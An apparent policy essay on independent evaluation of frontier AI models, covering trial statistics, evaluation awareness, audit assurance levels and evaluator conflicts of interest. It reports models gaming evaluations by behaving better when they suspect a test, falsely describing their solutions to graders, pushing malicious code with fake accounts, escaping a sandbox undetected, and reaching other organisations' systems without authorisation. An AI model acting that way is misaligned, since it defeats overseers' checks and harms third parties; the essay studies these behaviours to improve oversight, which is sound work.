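### Why a passed test is weak evidence

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could take over a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a person an estimated 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). If the model's true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who ran the test once had a 70% chance of seeing it fail,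 and one who ran it three times had a 34% chance of seeing it fail every time. Better tools or more computing time might also have raised the rate, so failure in one evaluator's tests does not show that a model is incapable of the attack.

Tests also leave out much of what happens in real use. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an auditor can assess a system correctly and still be wrong about the company. A developer has many versions of its models, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, and the auditor may have seen only the best behaved. A relaxed filter setting or a new tool can make last month's result out of date even if the model hasn't changed. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when a program sends it the task in pieces. Strong protections around the product also don't stop a thief who has copied the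 model from running it without them.

Two evaluators can also get very different numbers for the same safeguard. Larch's original filter blocked 93% of dangerous requests, but about half of people who tried ten times would have got through. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, found no broad safety test that everyone applies the same way to all the leading models. Organisations differ in how many attempts they allow, what kind of attacker they assume and who judges the answers.

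Automated judges can also score a model's answers wrongly. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) cites research in which models gave deceptive answers to dangerous requests and fooled every automated judge that looked only at the output. If such an answer is convincing but useless, the judge counts a failed attack as a success, and the model is safer than its score indicates.

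### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some models now behave better when they recognize a test, much as a person may when they know an inspector is watching.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was, and a model that does reach that conclusion may still behave as it otherwise would have. The figure therefore shows how often suspicion of being tested could affect behaviour, but evaluators still have to find out how much the behaviour actually changes.

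One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used the wording that seemed most likely to show an effect, and its author calls the results very tentative.

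Anthropic has also looked for awareness of testing inside its models, using tools that read their internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that this awareness affected a real choice in 43% of the automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

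OpenAI and Apollo Research have produced better evidence of cause and effect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that they saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) is more reassuring. In openly available models, it found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it studied the behaviour in depth in just one model. The size of the effect probably varies a good deal between models, so an evaluator would have to measure it for each one.

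Awareness of being tested can also mislead in the other direction. In AISI's July test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real software maintainer and was wrong about who was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to have believed nothing was real.

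That advice seems right, and it means bad behaviour in a test should count for more than good behaviour. Later models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that Larch's model takes a dangerous action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. It runs *n* tasks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

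(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If an evaluator runs *n* trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%, and lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the evaluator needs about 47,000 trials in total to reach the same bound.

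A model that fails in only 1 of every 10,000 tasks may still not be very safe. If it carries out 2 million tasks a day, it will fail 200 times a day.

Real tests are much smaller. AISI's July exercise had 122 runs across seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 43 runs of Mythos 5, nine of which included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. A few dozen runs were enough to expose such a common fault, but if all 43 had been clean, the upper bound on its rate would still have been about 7%. Long tasks are also expensive to run, and at $50 of computing each, 30,000 of them would cost $1.5 million.

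The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of failure, so 30,000 slight variations on one task provide far less evidence than 30,000 different tasks. It also assumes that the tasks resemble those customers will set and that the evaluator notices every failure. An evaluator that notices only half the failures needs twice as many trials. For example, peralice nearly dismissed some of Fable 5.2's failures as errors by the automated grader because the model's descriptions of its own solutions were false.

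The rule also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would outside. If a model took 96% of trials for tests and never misbehaved in those, only 1,200 of 30,000 clean trials would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. (AISI's 96% counted something weaker, so this is only an illustration.) The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test would be 3/1,200, or 1 in 400. The evaluator would need 750,000 clean trials to get back to 1 in 10,000, and if the model recognised every test, no number would be enough.

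An evaluator can sometimes establish a low failure rate with fewer trials by combining safeguards. Suppose 300 clean trials suggest that Larch's model misbehaves in under 1% of tasks, and a separate monitor catches all 300 misdeeds that the evaluator plants, which suggests that it misses under 1%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the model will misbehave undetected in fewer than 1 task in 10,000, and the evaluator needs only 600 trials to show this. Engineers use the same reasoning for aircraft with duplicate systems.

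But a model trying to avoid detection will pick the misdeeds that the monitor is likely to miss, so the failures aren't independent. AISI tested this in a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. In the version with the weakest protections, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. AISI had switched off the model's usual safeguards, and the monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning.

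Random sampling is the wrong way to test for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. A skilled tester will learn more by spending a week looking for a way past Larch's filter than by having a program send it 30,000 ordinary requests.

### What each kind of access allows

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators can only send a model requests and read its answers. An evaluator with this access can confirm that a model is able to do something by seeing the model do it. But it can't easily tell whether a model that doesn't help with a weapon is unable to or is refusing, and it can't tell whether a model is behaving well because it is being tested. If the company switches off the filters or supplies a version trained without refusals, the evaluator can tell inability from refusal and see what would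 happen if the safeguards failed.

Reading the model's written reasoning helps with the second problem, because the evaluator can see whether the model suspected a test or found the answer by cheating. But the written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of the model's thinking. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, even when it wrote down no working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. An evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in the text should therefore be less reassured than a year ago.

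An evaluator with access to the model's weights can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a hidden ability appears. It can look for internal signs that the model has detected a test, suppress them and run the same trials again. If the failure rate then rises from, say, 7% to 34%, the evaluator learns roughly how far to distrust the original result. The tools for this are still imperfect, and a company should share the weights only with an evaluator that has very good security.

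Evaluating one model won't reveal that the company has another, so an evaluator also needs access to the company's records and staff. An evaluator can find an undisclosed training run in records of how the company used its computing power, and can learn from interviews whether a safety committee saw the results before a release. METR relied on this sort of access during its eleven weeks at Anthropic.

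Records can also contain far more trials than an evaluator could run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million test and training transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. The company already knew of four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and found no others as serious. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four.

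All four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A testing organisation that can't isolate a dangerous model can cause the harm it is testing for, so its competence in security matters as much as its skill with models.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

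In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. An audit can have a high level even if it concludes that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and some internal documents | Dangers that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company conceals |
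| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals of several systems, safety documents, decision records and staff | Carelessness; favourable results picked from a larger set; gaps between policy and practice | Secret training runs; problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
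| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus checks on the hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on development.

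Readiness is a bigger obstacle than money. AAL-1 was possible in January, and the paper lists METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. It projected that AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The FRONTIER Act's assessments, with their continuing access to records, staff and systems, would probably amount to AAL-2 or a little more.

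The levels mostly track how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor. An AAL-4 audit of Larch could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the company had no secret models and that its filter had blocked 990 of 1,000 test requests, but it might leave open whether those requests resembled a real attacker's. If they did not, the result would be of little use for judging the danger, however high the level of assurance. The higher levels include some work on the model itself, such as checks at AAL-2 for deliberate underperformance, but those checks rely on the same unfinished science as everyone else's.

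Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and to lapse automatically when any of them changes.

### How many evaluators there are

There is no reliable count of people qualified to do this work, partly because nobody has agreed on the qualifications. A certified body of assessors did not yet exist in June 2026, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of an OpenAI proposal. Brundage and colleagues refer to a small pool of technical experts, many of whom own shares in the companies they would examine. Only a handful of specialist organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, have repeatedly tested frontier models before release. The most experienced evaluator may be a government body, AISI, which had studied more than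 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The number of evaluators needed may not be enormous. METR's study of one question at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. If a law required a study of that size on four dangers, three times a year, at five companies, the total would be 1,650 person-weeks a year, enough work for about 36 people. Biology trials and long attacks on safeguards would add to that, though later rounds should take less time than the first. Even if the true figure is five times higher, the country would need fewer than 200 evaluators. Finding them will be difficult mainly because they need rare skills, their employers need excellent security, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

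Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan concludes instead that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private profession built from nothing. But it would need enough staff to keep up with every release. OpenAI's proposal would require a federal evaluation before release, but the company could release the model anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline.

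Several groups have proposed ways to certify private evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want a tiered accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialities. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to supervise the programme, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends an agreed list of skills, regular checks of competence, public registers of members, and disciplinary procedures with published outcomes.

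The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the judgment about evaluators' competence to the Under Secretary, who would review staff qualifications before granting a licence. The partner who signs each report would also have to certify that the evaluator was qualified to do the work. Qualifications on paper are a weak guide in such a new field. A better check would be for officials to plant a fault in a model and see which applicants find it.

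*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Trahan's office, would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review the market for evaluators every year. The GAO would count the evaluators, assess their capacity and independence, identify barriers to entry, and recommend ways to protect evaluators' independence. Its first report would be due within a year of enactment. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the first licence followed on 1 January 2028, Congress would have the report by 1 March 2028, ten months before the duty to hire an evaluator began.

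The timing would be useful because the duty could take effect before there were enough evaluators. A single licensed evaluator with room for one client is enough to start the one-year period for every company above the size limit. But the GAO would not have to check whether the evaluators' conclusions were sound. A market with six independent firms and plenty of spare capacity could look healthy in the report even if all six had missed the same fault.

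### Is the science ready for a mandate?

Critics of an early mandate worry that it will produce meaningless certificates. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI self-improvement, and that even tests for cyber and weapons risks lack a common standard. An evaluator who must give an opinion anyway may run whatever tests exist and sign the form. The public then believes the model has been properly checked, and the company has a document to show a court. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call urgently for better measurement tools.

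An audit mandate can fail even when the measurement is easy. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of automated hiring tools, and comparing how often a tool selects men and women takes only simple arithmetic. Yet the Center for Democracy and Technology writes that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Supporters reply that no industry had a mature science of safety when regulation began, and that the legal duty to prove safety produced that science. They usually mention aviation and medicines. Fathom adds that the FRONTIER Act doesn't fix any test in law, so evaluators could improve their methods each year.

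The history of medicines supports part of this. The United States first required evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent had killed about 100 people. The law prescribed no particular test. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, used the law to hold back thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. She did so because the manufacturer's evidence was thin, and she could see that without a settled science of birth defects.

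However, researchers had the main scientific tool before the mandate. British researchers published a randomised trial of a tuberculosis drug in 1948, and it was 1962 before Congress made companies conduct and pay for well-controlled studies of whether their drugs worked. For the previous 24 years, the law hadn't required evidence that a drug worked, so approval had meant little on that question. When experts reviewed the roughly 3,400 products approved under the earlier rules, they judged about 1,000 ineffective.

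Similarly, the United States began certifying aircraft in 1926, when a federal research body founded in 1915 was already running wind tunnels. Certificates could still be badly wrong. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in Britain in 1952 after a section of its cabin had withstood about twice the normal working pressure. In 1953 the same section survived roughly 16,000 pressure cycles. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights. The original high-pressure test had strengthened the metal in the test section, so it lasted much longer than the cabins that carried passengers. Evaluation awareness now creates the same difficulty for AI, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

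So mandates helped build the science, but public research also contributed, and many people died first. Aviation regulators could learn from each crash, and drug regulators from each trial. Nobody wants to learn about AI-assisted epidemics from real outbreaks, though regulators can learn something from lesser incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. Regulators in both industries could also refuse permission to sell, which gave companies a strong reason to pay for better evidence. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Massachusetts proposal includes that power, so the comparison supports a stricter law than either.

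The critics are right that no evaluator can now certify that a frontier model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. An evaluator can still provide useful information by finding faults and reporting the limits of its tests. It could report, for example, that it saw no failures in 300 trials, that the failure rate might be as high as 1%, and that the model showed signs of detecting the test in most trials. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to describe their methods and any limits on their work, which should encourage such candour. But it would also require them to give an opinion on whether safeguards are adequate, and most readers will look at that first.

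Khan's more serious warning is that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal methods and evaluators exist, there may be a period with neither. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The bill's compliance audits would begin a year after enactment, but its licensed assessments could not begin until there is an evaluator to do them, which may take years. Congress could avoid the worst of this gap by letting states keep their evaluation duties until the first federal assessments are under way.

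## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator may be skilled enough to find the weakness in Larch's filter and still have a reason to understate it. Suppose two licensed evaluators, Ash and Birch, bid for Larch's business. Ash plans to try a hundred rewordings of each dangerous request, and Birch plans to try five. The government has approved both plans. Larch expects Ash to recommend expensive repairs, so it hires Birch. Ash has lost a client by being thorough, even though nobody lied or took a bribe. If other developers choose the same way, Ash will have to relax its tests or close.

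Licensing prevents this only if the licensor notices. An official would have to retest the filter to see that five rewordings were too few, because Birch's report concludes that the safeguards are adequate. Banning payment by results helps a little, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor on a fixed fee may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

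### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when a company doesn't choose or pay its own evaluator comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

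A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, yet plants paid about $480 on average and could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 plants at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reformed system differed in four ways:

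- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The colleges held certificates for a different class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.
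- In the second year, the fund paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The colleges also visited a sample of plants under the usual system, where auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. An auditor inventing a reading would want it to pass without looking suspiciously low, and nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

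The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not just from better firms joining the scheme.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties, made most of the reductions. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was only slightly over.

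This suggests a weakness in the FRONTIER Act. Because the Act sets no fine for a developer that rejects its evaluator's advice, even honest reports may change little.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. A central fund does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, as does random assignment if the fee is too low to pay for the work. Two years may also be too short to reveal whether auditors and the people checking them would eventually collude.

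A bigger difficulty in applying the result to AI is that a pollution reading can be checked by having a second team measure the same chimney ten days later. If Ash and Birch disagree about whether Larch's safeguards are adequate, officials may not know which of them is wrong. Rechecks would work best on the measurable parts of an assessment, such as how many of 1,000 requests the filter blocks, or whether a published method of bypassing it still works.

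### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in 1970 the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, according to a Senate investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Brookings reports that this revenue was close to $5 billion a year by 2006.

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and needed high grades to sell them. Most subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) ended up in such securities, and at least one agency rated most of the securities investment grade, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave many of them AAA, the top grade, and from July 2007 downgraded the vast majority of those to junk. Senate investigators found that analysts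 at both agencies had known the loans were getting riskier, and that accurate ratings would have reduced the agencies' profits.

The credit rating agencies had government approval throughout. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) officially designated them, and other rules relied on their grades, for example to set how much capital a bank had to hold. This status did not make them strict, but it guaranteed them customers. A licensed AI evaluator would also have clients who needed its report by law.

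The crisis alone doesn't prove that being paid by issuers caused the agencies' mistakes. Their models drew on years when house prices had rarely fallen nationwide, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistakes. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite provide stronger evidence. One found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them. The other compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

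Issuer-paid ratings proved far more reliable for ordinary company bonds than for mortgage securities. In the mortgage business, a few banks brought the rating agencies many deals and could easily take them elsewhere, and the securities were new and hard to judge. Evaluators of frontier AI also have few potential clients, and the models are at least as hard to judge.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by comparing AI with aviation, where Boeing does not decide alone whether an aircraft is ready to fly. This is legally true, but Boeing employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of them to approve designs on its behalf, but Boeing pays and manages them. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing also selected them.

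The 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. A House committee later published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported potential undue pressure.

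The case shows how delegation can leave a regulator unable to judge the work done in its name. It is weaker evidence about outside evaluators, because Boeing's own employees did the checking, which is closer to Larch testing its own filter. Delegation was also not the only failure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and they could have deceived an independent evaluator too. The FAA had also delegated this kind of work for decades while flying became much safer. Congress kept the system in 2020 but required the FAA to approve the employees Boeing selects.

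### Company accounts and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other services, mainly consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it objected to the accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which left companies paying their auditors but changed many other rules.

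The act gave the choice of auditor to a committee of directors independent of management and barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the same client. The partner in charge of an audit has to step aside after five years. A new non-profit board registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them or bar them from auditing. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

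Serious accounting restatements became less common in the years that followed, but it is hard to tell how much the auditors' new independence contributed, because companies also had to improve their internal controls and their executives had to certify the accounts personally. In 2023 the inspectors still judged that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They deliberately choose riskier audits, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, but auditors seem to cut corners even when they know their work may be inspected.

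The inspection board is probably the most useful part of this history for AI. It makes an auditor answerable to someone besides the client, and it would be easier to copy than a complete change in who pays.

### Conflict-of-interest rules in the AI bills

The FRONTIER Act has clearer rules on conflicts of interest for its compliance audit than for its more demanding licensed assessment. For the audit, the U.S. House text itself bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer, as well as payment that depends on the result. The section on licensed assessments contains neither ban and leaves the details to the Under Secretary's licensing rules.

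Those rules must require evaluators to disclose where their money comes from and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The partner who signs each report must certify that the evaluator is free from conflicts, "as defined by regulations."

A licence requires an evaluator to be independent of the AI industry, which is stricter than requiring independence from one client. Any evaluator would find this requirement hard to meet if it were read literally, because developers hire the evaluators, and an evaluator that does only this work would earn all its income from AI companies. The Under Secretary will have to decide how much industry income disqualifies an evaluator.

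Brundage and colleagues note that regulators in other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. The bill's size test probably covers too few companies for every evaluator to have that many clients, especially if several evaluators share them. An evaluator could stay under the limit by also testing ordinary AI products for, say, hospitals and banks, or the Under Secretary could set a higher limit. Either would be better than having no limit.

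The bill does not limit how long an evaluator can serve one developer, require a waiting period before its staff join a client, or stop a developer from replacing an evaluator after an unfavorable report. The regulations could do all three. A rule on dismissal seems especially important. The Under Secretary could require a developer to explain any change of evaluator and require the outgoing evaluator to send its unfinished findings to the government. Larch could still dismiss Ash, but would gain less by doing so.

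The Illinois law and the Massachusetts proposal also let the company choose its evaluator. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations for a trial lasting several years, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The essay objects to these schemes mainly because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It favours compulsory insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk has its own money at stake.

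### Other ways to choose and pay

A government could assign evaluators. Larch would still pay a fee, but an official would pick Ash or Birch from the licensed list, at random or by expertise. Congress considered this for credit ratings after the financial crisis, and a section of the U.S. Code, *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*, required the SEC to study whether it was feasible. In December 2012, the SEC compared an assignment system with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC never set up an assignment system, and issuers still choose their raters. This shows how easily a reform can stall when the affected industry opposes it, but it doesn't show that assignment fails.

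Assigning evaluators to developers also has drawbacks. An evaluator that doesn't have to win clients has less reason to improve, and a yearly lottery would waste the months it spends learning a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A three-year term that the developer could not end without the government's consent might suit AI.

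A second design is a levy that every large developer would pay into a fund, which would then pay the evaluators. If a thorough programme of assessment cost $5 million a year per developer, five developers would need $25 million. Five companies that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending test would each spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, or $16.7 billion together, so a levy of 0.15% of that spending would cover the assessments. The bill already charges large developers a fee, but only to run their registration system. A levy would do little to make evaluators independent if developers could still choose them, because an evaluator would want to be chosen again.

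Rotation limits how long an evaluator can stay with one client. The next evaluator may catch what the last one missed, and an evaluator who expects a successor has a reason to be careful. The European Union generally makes large listed companies change audit firms after ten years. But rotation seems weak by itself. Auditors in Gujarat falsely passed 29% of readings despite a three-year limit, because each new auditor still depended on plants for work. There may also be too few AI evaluators to rotate.

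A public body that tests models directly has no client, so it doesn't need Larch's fee, but it still needs Larch's cooperation unless it has a legal right of access. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit capable testers. Brundage and colleagues report that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and that its American counterpart, CAISI, has substantially fewer resources.

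Governments have conflicts of interest too. A government that buys a company's models, or wants its national companies to lead the world, has reasons to avoid an embarrassing finding. Public bodies can also be weak inspectors. Gujarat's high court created the private audits because official inspections seemed to be failing, and the FAA delegates work to Boeing partly because it lacks the staff to do it all itself.

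The most practical arrangement may be for private evaluators to do most of the evaluations and a public body to repeat a random sample of them. This would need far fewer officials than testing every model, and it comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act allows officials to order a repeat assessment, but it does not set a minimum number of repeats or require someone other than the developer to choose who does them.

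Brundage and colleagues list insurers and large business customers as other possible sources of payment. They recommend no single model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they want progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026. Their higher assurance levels would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

### Staff who change sides

An evaluator's staff may hope to work for Larch or may have worked there already. Someone expecting a job offer has a reason to please the company. Former employees may hold shares or be judging a system their friends built, but they are also among the few people who know where to look for problems.

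Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, and a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they examine, and other team members would disclose theirs. Selling shares can be difficult while a company is private. If a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, recent former employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

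Finance has rules that AI regulators could borrow. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an audit firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A credit rating agency must review its past ratings of an issuer when an analyst who worked on them leaves to join that issuer. A version of the credit rating rule for AI would require an evaluation firm to re-examine its reports on a developer if the lead evaluator went to work there. The rule wouldn't stop anyone from changing jobs, which is an advantage in such a small field.

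Staff can also move between an evaluator and the body that supervises it. Starting in 2015, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the American inspection board planned to review, partly through former board employees it had hired. KPMG then reworked some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Random rechecks work only if the evaluator doesn't know which part of its work officials will repeat.

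Non-profit evaluators also have ties to the industry. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI, a research institute founded by former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage to promote frontier AI auditing, has accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage says these donors would love to see more accountability, which is plausible, and a gift from an employee isn't a payment from the company. But *Frontier AI Auditing* also has several co-authors who work for organisations that might win business from a mandate, including METR and Apollo Research. These co-authors know more than most people about how to do evaluations, and they have an interest in more evaluations being done.

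### When a licence at risk is enough

Supporters of licensed evaluators reply that an evaluator can lose its licence as well as a client. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence. Fathom argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market of licensed experts would keep the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. An evaluator known for honest work should also attract developers that want customers to believe their reports.

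The threat of losing its licence can be enough to keep an evaluator honest, depending on how often officials catch soft reports. Suppose Birch makes a profit of $1 million a year from each of three clients, and a harsh report makes Larch 40 percentage points more likely to leave. A harsh report then costs Birch an expected $400,000 a year. If Birch writes a soft report instead, it risks losing its licence and the whole $3 million. With a 5% chance that officials detect the soft report and revoke the licence, the expected loss is only $150,000, so Birch is better off writing the soft report. Honesty becomes the better choice once the chance of detection rises above about 13%. That threshold would be 4% with ten clients and 40% with one.

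This leaves out professional pride, which keeps many evaluators honest, and the extra clients that a reputation for leniency might bring. It also assumes that officials are willing to revoke a licence. If Birch were one of only two evaluators, it would know that revoking its licence could leave some developers with nobody to assess them.

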